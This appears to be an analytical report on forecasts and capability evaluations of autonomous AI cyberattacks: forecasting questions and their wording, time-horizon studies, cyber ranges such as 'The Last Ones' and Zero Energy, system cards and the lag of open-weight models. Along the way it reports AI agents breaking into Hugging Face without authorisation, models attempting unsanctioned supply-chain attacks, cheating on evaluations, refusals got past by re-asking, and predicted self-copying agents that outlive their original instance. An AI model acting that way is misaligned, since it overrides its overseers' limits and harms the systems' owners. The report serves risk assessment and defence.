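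Google considers it highly likely that attackers will keep using frameworks like exploit_agent against organisations around the world. Otto reports that Google's investigators had also seen a group linked to China building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage. A finished version might test the NCSC's 2025 judgement better than exploit_agent did, because a state group could supply it with previously unknown flaws and direct it at well-defended targets. But espionage is meant to stay hidden, so if such a system succeeds before the end of 2027, the public may not learn of it until after that deadline.

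## What forecasters expect, and how a question's wording changes the answer

Forecasting platforms and expert panels make numerical forecasts of future events. They usually set rules in advance, called resolution criteria, for deciding whether an event happened. The forecasts below cover events related to AI-driven crime, such as damage from AI-enabled attacks, break-ins by AI systems and the ratings that an AI company gives its own models. None of them forecasts when AI-driven crime will run without meaningful human direction.

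### Forecasts of damage

The website Metaculus combines volunteers' probabilities into a community forecast. Users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The community put the chance at 1%, and it didn't happen. Their similar question, *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed*, stood at 5% among 63 forecasters in October 2024. Both questions depended on what people blamed, so an attack run entirely by AI would have counted as a "no" if everyone had blamed ordinary hackers.

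The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) required far less damage. An attack that disrupted critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026 could count if it caused a two-hour outage or a loss above $1 million. The final forecast was 4%, and the question resolved "no". AI's part could be small, since AI-written deceptive emails would qualify, as would credible reports that used a term like "AI-enabled". But the attackers needed links to a state, so an attack by an ordinary criminal gang would not have counted, no matter how little a person directed it.

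The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If such an event happens at all, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will happen by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives about 16% by 2031, but this is a rough estimate because different people may have given the two figures. Such an event could be an accident, or an attack that a person directed at every step.

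LEAP's experts also forecast the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. They expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Many respondents thought deepfakes and personalised messages would drive the increase. A fraudster can use both and still choose every victim, so losses could triple even if every crime remained under meaningful human direction.

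### Forecasts of break-ins that nobody ordered

Two forecasts come closer to the question of human direction. By July 2025, 14 forecasters had answered Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), which concerns systems outside the AI's designated environment. Their median date was 10 July 2028, with a one-in-four chance that it would happen before 30 January 2027. On a plain reading of the question, OpenAI's agents did this when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two years before the median date. The forecasters had given a date that early a reasonable chance, so this doesn't show that they were badly calibrated.

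On Manifold, where people bet play money, the market *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* gave an 88% chance in April 2025 that this would happen before 2033. The market's background text emphasizes actions that an AI's creators might not have predicted. That fits the Hugging Face break-in much better than it fits a criminal's agent following instructions, so both forecasts are mostly about AI systems acting without a criminal operator.

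### Graded predictions, surveys and scenarios

The investor Nathan Benaich publishes the State of AI Report, an annual review that includes grades for the previous year's predictions. The 2025 edition predicted that a deepfake or agent-driven cyberattack would trigger the first emergency NATO or UN debate on AI security. Before the grading, the State of AI Report's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident* specified that a particular attack had to cause an urgent session, so a scheduled debate would not count. Benaich (2026) released *The State of AI Report 2026* on 8 October. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists the verdict as "partial", because AI risks had reached the UN Security Council on 23 September but nobody had established that an attack triggered an emergency debate. Under the criterion specified before the grading, the prediction was a miss.

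The State of AI Report (2026) grades its ten predictions from 2025 as two hits, five partials and three misses, which is a score of 20% if only hits count and 45% if a partial earns half a point. The grades are the report's own, although it gives a reason for each. The predictions have no probabilities attached, so readers can't tell which were made with confidence.

Two of their predictions for 2027 are relevant. One is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of a closed frontier model from a leading AI lab. The other is that a deployed agent will copy itself outside its environment and keep operating after its original instance shuts down. An agent that did this would have part of what it needs to pass the removal test, but someone could have ordered it to copy itself for a harmless purpose.

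*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people responded to AI Digest's yearly forecasting survey for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that the survey helps track a view of the future in which AI speeds up AI research and brings many risks, so it isn't mainly about crime. The survey's community also contributed a Metaculus question about a company's cyber rating, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*. It resolved "yes" because OpenAI reported a model with at least a Medium cybersecurity score before safeguards, but such a rating doesn't show who directs an attack.

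The AI Futures Project's survey, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, also offers a small clue about timing. Results on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, improved faster in 2025 than the forecasters had collectively predicted, while AI's prominence as a public issue grew more slowly than expected.

The same group wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July 2026. The scenario's supporting *Security Forecast*, which is concerned with the theft of model weights and research secrets, ranks attackers by resources, up to state operations with about 1,000 people and $1 billion. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), a later revision of the group's forecast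 dates, relies on estimates of how much AI speeds up coding. Neither the ranking of attackers nor the estimates of AI progress show when criminals will stop making decisions.

The main forecasts are below. Outcomes are as of 5 December 2026.

| Event | Who answered, and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion infrastructure disaster attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025 | 84 Metaculus users, 2023–2024 | 1% | No |
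| State-linked, AI-enabled disruption of G20 infrastructure before July 2026 | 67 RAND forecasters, December 2025 to July 2026 | 4% | No |
| AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | LEAP panel, May to June 2026 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% | Open |
| AI gains unauthorised access outside its environment | 14 Metaculus users, July 2025 | Median July 2028 | Happened in July 2026, on a plain reading |
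| AI reportedly gains unauthorised access independently before 2033 | Manifold traders, April 2025 | 88% | Happened in July 2026, on a plain reading |
| OpenAI reports a model at Medium or above for cybersecurity by the end of 2025 | 8 Metaculus users | No figure published with the result | Yes |
| AI-driven attack triggers an emergency NATO or UN debate | State of AI Report, 2025 | Predicted without a probability | "Partial" |
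| AI-led theft of a leading model's weights | State of AI Report, October 2026 | Predicted for 2027 without a probability | Open |
| Agent copies itself and outlives its original instance | State of AI Report, October 2026 | Predicted for 2027 without a probability | Open |

### How wording changes what a percentage means

In 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most closely matched a slow, moderate or rapid scenario for AI progress. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. An expert certain that progress will be moderate could give that answer if they expected 23% of the panel to judge it rapid. Readers took the figure in LEAP's report as the experts' probability of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025) objected to the question's framing in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal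 Expert AI Panel"*. The institute then reworded the result to match the question, according to an update in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

A single word in a question's criteria can also exclude an event that seems clearly to qualify. LEAP's experts gave even odds that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the "initial" release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the suspension because Anthropic had already released the models.

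### One question with three sets of criteria

Suppose a platform had opened the question "Will a fully autonomous AI cyberattack occur by the end of 2026?" Each of these criteria is a reasonable reading of "fully autonomous":

- **Execution:** no person typed commands or approved steps during the technical part of the attack.
- **Selection:** no person chose the victim or supplied the servers, accounts or credentials.
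- **After launch:** once the agent had started, no person's choice affected the attack, including the ransom terms and what happened to any payment.

The two strongest criminal candidates from 2026 resolve as follows.

| Criteria | JADEPUFFER | exploit_agent |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Yes | Yes for the break-in, cannot be determined for what followed |
| Selection | No | No |
| After launch | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined |

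JADEPUFFER meets the execution criteria because the agent corrected its own errors faster than a person could have. The unknown origin of the database credentials doesn't change this if supplying them counts as preparation. Their origin would matter under the selection criteria, but JADEPUFFER fails those anyway because a person chose the victim and provided the servers.

Under the execution criteria, a question about exploit_agent resolves "yes" if it covers only the break-in. If it also covers exploring the victim's network and stealing data, the answer is unknown, because a person may have run the scripts for those steps. Under the selection criteria, the question resolves "no" even if the system picked every French website itself, because somebody had to supply the keys for the language models.

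Establishing that nobody intervened after launch is much harder. Clark reports that JADEPUFFER's agent set up the first compromised machine to contact the attacker's server every 30 minutes, so anyone watching the server would have known that the access still worked. The ransom note also gave an email address that appears in no threat database or victim forum. An operator might have been reading the replies, or the agent might have invented the address. Google's evidence on exploit_agent doesn't include a payment, so the criteria would also need to state whether an attack that earns nothing can qualify.

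A crime can meet the selection criteria without meeting the after-launch ones, or the reverse. If an operator picks a hospital, rents a server, starts the agent and never returns, the crime would meet only the after-launch criteria. It would meet only the selection criteria if the agent chose the victim but the operator negotiated the ransom. A forecaster therefore can't treat a probability for one set of criteria as an upper or lower limit on the probability for the other.

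A platform could instead follow the RAND question and accept the wording of credible reports. Both cases would then resolve "yes", since Sysdig called JADEPUFFER "end-to-end" and Otto's headline called Google's case the first fully automated AI cyberattack. This rule is easy to apply, but news coverage is often less careful than the investigation behind it. In Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, the analyst Aaron Walton complains that many second-hand reports on JADEPUFFER focus only on the language model and overlook the operator.

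The standard of evidence can change a forecast even when the forecaster's view of the world stays the same. The probability that a question resolves "yes" is

P(yes) = P(event) × P(yes | event) + P(no event) × P(yes | no event).

In a made-up example, a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that an attack with no human choices after launch will happen. Under strict rules, investigators must confirm the attack. If they would confirm a real one 25% of the time, and wrongly confirm one 2% of the time when none had happened, the right forecast is about 16% (0.60 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.02). If a press label is enough, those rates might be 90% and 50%, and the forecast rises to 74%. Two platforms could therefore publish 16% and 74% even if their forecasters agreed on the chance of an attack, because one question depends on what investigators confirm and the other on what newspapers report.

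### A question that investigators could resolve

A better question would rely on records that investigators have obtained, such as the session logs that Unit 42 recovered from the server behind the DeepSeek agent. *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point studied criminals' use of Artex, an AI hacking platform, from inside the operators' consoles. Its researchers found that attackers can set an objective and leave agents to pursue it.

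A question based on such records could read: "During 2027, will an AI agent break into at least three organisations that it chose itself, without human input after its first instruction?" It would resolve "yes" if evidence published by 30 June 2028 met all of these conditions:

1. The agent gained unauthorised access to three or more unrelated organisations for an operator with an unlawful aim. Authorised security tests and AI companies' own evaluations don't count.
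2. Investigators recovered the operator's instructions, which left at least 100 organisations to choose from, and the logs show the agent comparing candidates and rejecting some.
3. The logs run without gaps from the first instruction to the third break-in and contain no human message, approval or login.
4. A court, a public agency or a research group with no product to sell examined the logs and reached the same conclusion.

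Labels such as "autonomous" would not count. The question should also have a third answer, "reported, but the record is incomplete", so that a lack of evidence isn't mistaken for evidence that people were in charge. The extra six months allow for the delay between an attack and its publication. The numbers three and 100 are judgement calls. The second condition excludes worms like WannaCry.

Among the known cases, JADEPUFFER and GTG-1002 would resolve "no" because people chose the victims. The Hugging Face break-in would need a separate question because it had no criminal operator. The third answer would probably apply to exploit_agent.

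UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes an operator who sent a DeepSeek agent one instruction over Telegram "and walked away". The agent broke into nothing, so the answer is "no". Even if it had succeeded, the incomplete surviving logs could not have shown that the operator really walked away.

This question leaves out payment because investigators can rarely tell who controls a cryptocurrency wallet. It is also biased towards counting careless criminals, because a crime can't resolve it as "yes" if the gang deleted its logs. Forecasters would have to estimate how often investigators happen to find logs as well as how often agents act alone, but they would know they were estimating both.

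### What elicited probabilities can show

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Checking this takes many resolved questions, and very few of those concern AI-driven attacks. Neither of the events given 1% and 4% chances in the table happened, but this is weak evidence that the forecasters had the odds right. If the true chance of each had been 15%, and the two were independent, there would still have been about a 72% chance (0.85²) that neither happened.

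Forecasters' records on AI in general are somewhat more informative. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders mostly overestimated it a little. AI 2027 also predicted faster progress than occurred. Superforecasters' dates for AI capabilities are therefore probably too late, but that may not hold for forecasts of criminals' willingness to trust an agent, which nobody has a comparable record of predicting.

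Probabilities also show where informed people disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when three groups expected AI to succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. METR added a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos to the relevant benchmark on 8 May, while the survey was still open, so people in the same group may have answered with different information.

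If an autonomous attack stays hidden, the question resolves "no", and forecasters who gave it a low probability score well even though the attack happened. If an event is contested, the person who resolves the question has to choose between Google's description and a sceptic's, which gives forecasters an incentive to predict that person's choice.

Companies with a stake in a question can also affect how it resolves. The question about OpenAI's cyber rating was resolved using the company's own report, and a security company that wants to announce a "first" has some control over whether a question about autonomous attacks resolves "yes". Platforms could measure part of this effect by giving the same forecasters two versions of a question, one that accepts a company's announcement and one that requires an outside check of the logs. If the forecasts were 70% and 15%, the forecasters would consider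 an announcement much more likely than a verified case.

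## What cyber evaluations imply about dates

Forecasting a date for autonomous attacks requires an assumption about how fast AI is improving at hacking. Researchers can measure this directly by giving models hacking tasks and recording how far they get. Time-horizon studies use many separate tasks to estimate the longest one a model can reliably complete. In cyber ranges, an agent tries to carry out a whole attack on a simulated computer network. Both designs measure technical skill, so they bear on the first two of the seven decisions in the checklist, the technical steps and the choice of flaws. The results can suggest when an agent could do that work alone, but not when an operator would stop making the other decisions.

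### How a time-horizon study works

Researchers collect tasks and find out how long each takes a skilled person, by timing experts or asking them to estimate. They then run a model on every task. Models tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so the researchers fit a curve showing how the success rate falls as human time rises. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Its 80% horizon is shorter because the model has to succeed more often. The researchers then plot the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates and calculate how long the horizon takes to double.

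A two-hour horizon describes tasks that take a person two hours. The model itself may need ten minutes or a day.

METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, developed this method for software tasks. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes an early attempt to apply it to hacking. In June 2025, the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes across five sets of hacking tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every five months. Each model got a single attempt at each task, so the results probably understate what the models could do.

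The firm Lyptus Research ran a larger study with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Two models from February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had a 50% horizon of roughly three hours. Going from the smaller study's six minutes to three hours in eight months would mean doubling about every seven weeks, far faster than the trend in either study. Most of that gap must therefore come from differences in tasks and methods, so horizons are safer to compare within a study than between studies.

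### The UK institute's estimates and their ceiling

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has revised its figures more than once, which makes them useful for judging how stable such estimates are. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a suite of small, self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. With a required success rate of 80% and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

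In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024. Leaving out any one earlier model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. METR's results on general software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period as AISI's 4.7-month estimate.

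AISI's suite is nearly too easy to measure the newest models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI needs some failures to estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls, so it can say that such a model's horizon is long but not how long. METR's general suite has the same limit, because no suite can reliably measure a horizon longer than its longest tasks.

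The token limit matters even more than the ceiling. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, found that the compute an agent needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a human. An agent uses millions of tokens on an hour-long task and billions on a week of work, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' 80% horizon from about two hours to about 14. It also made the trend over the previous year about 60% steeper, because newer models gain more from a higher limit.

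| Estimate | Success level | Horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 50% | 6 minutes | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% | About 3 hours | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | Not given | 4.7 months |
| AISI, summer 2026, 2.5 million tokens | 80% | About 2 hours | Not given |
| AISI, summer 2026, 50 million tokens | 80% | About 14 hours | Trend about 60% steeper than at 2.5 million |
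| METR's software tasks, as AISI calculates | 80% | Not given | 4.2 months |

### Cyber ranges, from two steps to a full attack

On a range, the agent has to link many skills in one long attack. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps to reach its goal. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

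*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in tokens added a similar amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a summary of the results, reports that the best model at the start of the period completed an average of fewer than two of the 32 steps on the corporate network. Opus 4.6, at the end of the period, averaged 9.8, or 15.6 with a larger budget, and reached step 22 in its best run.

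In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones". A newer version finished it in six of ten attempts and also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. The newer Mythos Preview version had no separate public launch, so counting model releases can miss some progress.

These were easy targets, because both networks were undefended and AISI had planted a way through them. AISI's next range, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger security controls. It has no planted route, and AISI didn't know in advance whether any path through it existed. AISI spent five months building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and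 GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results that prompted the NCSC's warning of 1 December.

| Model | Zero Energy runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The agents formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

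The model succeeded in all 12 runs but may still fail sometimes. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, luck is unlikely to explain a jump from no successes to all successes between one model and its successor.

### The autumn system cards

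OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, retired two of the company's older hacking tests because models now solve almost everything in them. In their place, it relies partly on trials in which Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system. Astra could use up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, and experts supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas.

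The browser attack worked after 29 hours, but experts then found that the test version lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. These trials were part of the evidence for Astra's Critical rating.

The card also reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw it had memorized, so OpenAI suspects that memorization of old flaws inflated the score. On a version limited to flaws disclosed after its training data ended, Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so memorization doesn't explain all of its improvement.

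*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, includes ten long attack scenarios. Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it solved nine of the ten at least once. On single tasks in evading detection, the two models scored almost the same, at 52% and 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas OpenAI described its browser and operating system targets as hardened. Different targets and computing budgets may explain the disagreement, but it is still a reason not to treat the Critical rating as proof that Astra can break into any system.

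### Turning a horizon into a date

To get a date from a horizon, a forecaster chooses a target length and calculates how many doublings away it is:

wait = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ present horizon).

If the present horizon is three hours and the target is 40 hours, a working week for one expert, the horizon must grow 13.3-fold, or about 3.7 doublings. That would take about 22 months with a doubling time of six months, 15 months with a doubling time of four, and 37 months with a doubling time of ten. Doubling times of four to ten months roughly cover the published range, from METR's 4.2 months to Lyptus's 9.8.

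AISI's more recent figures imply very different dates depending on the token budget. The table counts from April 2026, when the newest models in AISI's computing study came out. It uses an 80% success rate and adds a second target of 160 hours, or a month's work for one expert. The last row divides the 4.7-month doubling time by 1.6 because the trend is steeper at the larger budget.

| Present horizon | Doubling time | 40-hour target | 160-hour target |
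|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours (2.5 million tokens) | 4.7 months | 20 months, December 2027 | 30 months, October 2028 |
| 14 hours (50 million tokens) | 4.7 months | 7 months, November 2026 | 17 months, September 2027 |
| 14 hours (50 million tokens) | 2.9 months | 4 months, August 2026 | 10 months, February 2027 |

The dates for the 40-hour target are 16 months apart, although every row describes the same models. The larger budget is more relevant to crime. An attacker who expects a large ransom has no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median Zero Energy run cost only $168.

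The method can fail badly, as a calculation from AISI's older numbers shows. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a 16-minute horizon, and in November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. At that rate, models would need 6.2 doublings to reach 80% success on the 20-hour range "The Last Ones", which they would do in late 2029. Mythos Preview completed that range in April 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra could solve a harder one in every run that finished.

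Replacing the eight-month doubling time with 4.7 months still gives early 2028, so the doubling time was only part of the error. The starting horizon was the larger mistake, because no model that AISI tested could finish "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. If a larger token budget had lengthened Sonnet 4.5's horizon as much as it did for the best models in 2026, the date would move to early 2027. That correction is generous because older models gain less from extra tokens, but it accounts for much of the gap.

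Under this formula, a factor-of-two error in the present horizon or the target moves the date by one doubling time, or about five months on AISI's figures. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect on the date when the target is further away. The think tank IAPS defined its highly autonomous agents by operations that take tens of hackers several months. If that means 20 people for three months, the target is about 9,600 hours of work, and the three rows of the table would give dates of early 2031, late 2029 and August 2028.

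Those last dates deserve little confidence. They come from extending the trend to work 800 times as long as the longest task in AISI's suite, and AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction. A horizon also measures work that one person does in sequence. Twenty hackers work partly in parallel, and 20 copies of an agent could too, which might make the date earlier. But coordinating a long operation may require skills that short tasks don't test.

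### Errors over a long attack

An agent that rarely fails at any single step can still often fail to complete a whole attack. If it succeeds at 98% of steps, its chance of completing 32 in a row is 0.98³², or about 52%. At 95% per step, the chance is about 19%. A criminal who needs one particular company's data might find even the better agent too unreliable to leave unsupervised.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs one. Agents do repair errors, as JADEPUFFER's did with its failed login. If the agent with a 95% success rate per step notices and fixes three-quarters of its failures, that rate rises to 98.75%, and its chance of finishing rises from 19% to about 67%. AISI thinks extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, which is often possible in hacking because an agent can test, for example, whether a password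 works.

Errors aren't independent either. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then stalled. It seems to have hit one step it couldn't do, rather than a series of unlucky failures. When a better model can do that step, its success rate for the whole attack may jump, as it did on Zero Energy. A forecaster who multiplies average success rates would miss that jump.

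Criminals also differ in how much reliability they need. An opportunist who tries 1,000 companies with a 2% success rate can expect 20 break-ins. For a 32-step attack to succeed 2% of the time, each step needs to succeed only about 88.5% of the time, even if no failed step is repaired. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median Zero Energy cost, 1,000 attempts would cost $168,000, or $8,400 per break-in. Whether this is profitable depends on the victims, but one large ransom could cover the full $168,000.

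This reply is strong for indiscriminate crime, but an average success rate of 2% doesn't guarantee 20 victims from 1,000 attempts, because the attempts might all fail for the same reason, such as a fix that every company has installed. Even if 20 attempts succeed, the 980 failures give defenders many chances to notice the attack and block the servers behind it.

An operator who needs a high success rate may have to wait much longer than one who can tolerate frequent failures. Suppose that each doubling of task length halves a model's odds of success. Raising the required success rate from 80% (odds of four to one) to 98% (49 to one) then shortens the horizon by 3.6 doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, an operator who requires 98% would wait about 17 months longer than one who accepts 80% for the same length of task. The halving is an assumption, but a stricter requirement causes a delay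 whenever success falls with task length.

### What the tests leave out

AISI's published range results all come from tests with no security team watching. On "The Last Ones" and Cooling Tower, agents also faced no penalty for setting off alerts. In a real company, an alert might lead someone to disconnect the machine or change the password the agent had just stolen. The agent would then face people who adapt, and its tendency to retry after a failure could expose it. In Irregular's results, the best clue to how much this matters, Astra improved greatly on long attacks but hardly at all on evasion. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges.

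The tests also begin after some of the most important decisions have been made. AISI chooses the network, and on its first two ranges it also supplies the foothold. A range has no possible victims to compare and no ransom to collect, so an agent could get a perfect score without showing that it can choose a profitable victim, rent a server under a false name or turn cryptocurrency into cash. Agents have rarely or never taken over these tasks in the reported campaigns, and better range scores are weak evidence of when they will.

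The removal test also requires a campaign to continue for a month without its operator, whereas GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted less than two days. An agent that works well for 40 hours might still lose track of its goal by the third week. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. AISI gives a cost of roughly $85 for 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6, so a billion tokens would cost about $850.

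The tests show even less about whether an agent would turn to crime unasked, because the researchers ask it to attack and usually switch off its safeguards. Other studies have examined whether agents go beyond their instructions, with mixed results. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI found in September that Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models, in simulations designed to test for this. The settings differ, so both findings could be right, but neither shows what Astra would do if somebody simply told it to make money.

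Unwanted behaviour can also distort measurements of skill. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer by a shortcut may seem better at hacking than it is, although the shortcut is sometimes itself a hack, as it was at Hugging Face.

### The delay before open models catch up

Most of these results come from closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Criminals who get around the service's safeguards still risk losing access in the middle of a campaign. With an open-weight model, they can remove the safeguards and nobody can cut them off. Test results with the safeguards off are therefore a better guide to what criminals could do with an equally capable open-weight model than to what they can do with Astra today.

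AISI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the four-month-old Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, but only the seven-month-old Opus 4.5 on the ranges. The range comparison rests on fewer tests but is closer to what a criminal would need for a whole campaign. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, gives a lag of 5.7 months for the earlier GLM-5, near the middle of AISI's estimate.

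The open models' safeguards barely slowed AISI down. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again. A range run of 100 million tokens cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and about $85 for Opus 4.6. But DeepSeek's model was a much weaker attacker, and got less far on "The Last Ones" than Sonnet 4.5 did.

Adding the delay to the date of a closed model's success gives a rough date for an open equivalent. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. With a delay of four to seven months, an open model would be able to solve Zero Energy between January and April 2027. A ten-month delay, the top of the 2025 range, would move that to July 2027.

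These dates may be too early, because AISI measured the delay before any open model had matched the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, about three months after those two models. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British institute and its US counterpart, found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that it was better than GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards didn't block offensive work. If the delay is still four to seven months, an open model would be expected to trail after three, so Kimi K3 does not settle whether the delay is growing. A better test will be whether any open model released by April 2027 can solve Zero Energy.

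## Reasons operators may stay in charge, and reasons they may drop out

An agent that can solve a cyber range could probably handle the technical side of many crimes, but a criminal still has to decide to let it run unsupervised. That decision depends on which tasks take up the criminal's time, how the criminal gets paid and what the criminal could lose if the agent makes a mistake. Some researchers infer from these considerations that AI will change cybercrime slowly, while others infer that human labour will soon be too slow and expensive for cybercrime.

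### Where the work and the risk lie

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied the use of AI in the cybercrime underground through more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels. They argue that coding skill matters less than outsiders assume, because most criminals reuse scripts and exploits that other people made. Tedious work such as administration, customer management and cashing out holds back many criminal businesses, and police and service providers keep trying to make it harder. An agent that only breaks into networks would not remove that limit.

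In posts up to January 2026, the researchers found almost no discussion of using agents to set up servers, manage hijacked computers or cash out, and no market in AI services for these tasks. If agents were doing them well, the researchers would have expected to see tutorials and paid tools. Since then, they have seen some forum members use agents for routine administration. The earlier silence is fairly weak evidence that agents weren't doing these tasks well, because successful criminals have reasons to keep quiet and open forums don't show what closed groups discuss.

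Laundering seems to have changed least. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) analysed 373,024 posts and comments from nine communities on the dark-web forum Dread and sorted the communities into six stages of fraud. Of the 50,761 accounts, 71.6% posted about only one stage. Laundering was largely a separate specialty, and its posts drew the most replies, which the researchers attribute to the complexity of the work. AI-related terms appeared in 1.04% of the posts and comments about hacking but only 0.04% of those about laundering. The data end in January 2026, cover fraud rather than ransomware, and show what people wrote about rather than what they did.

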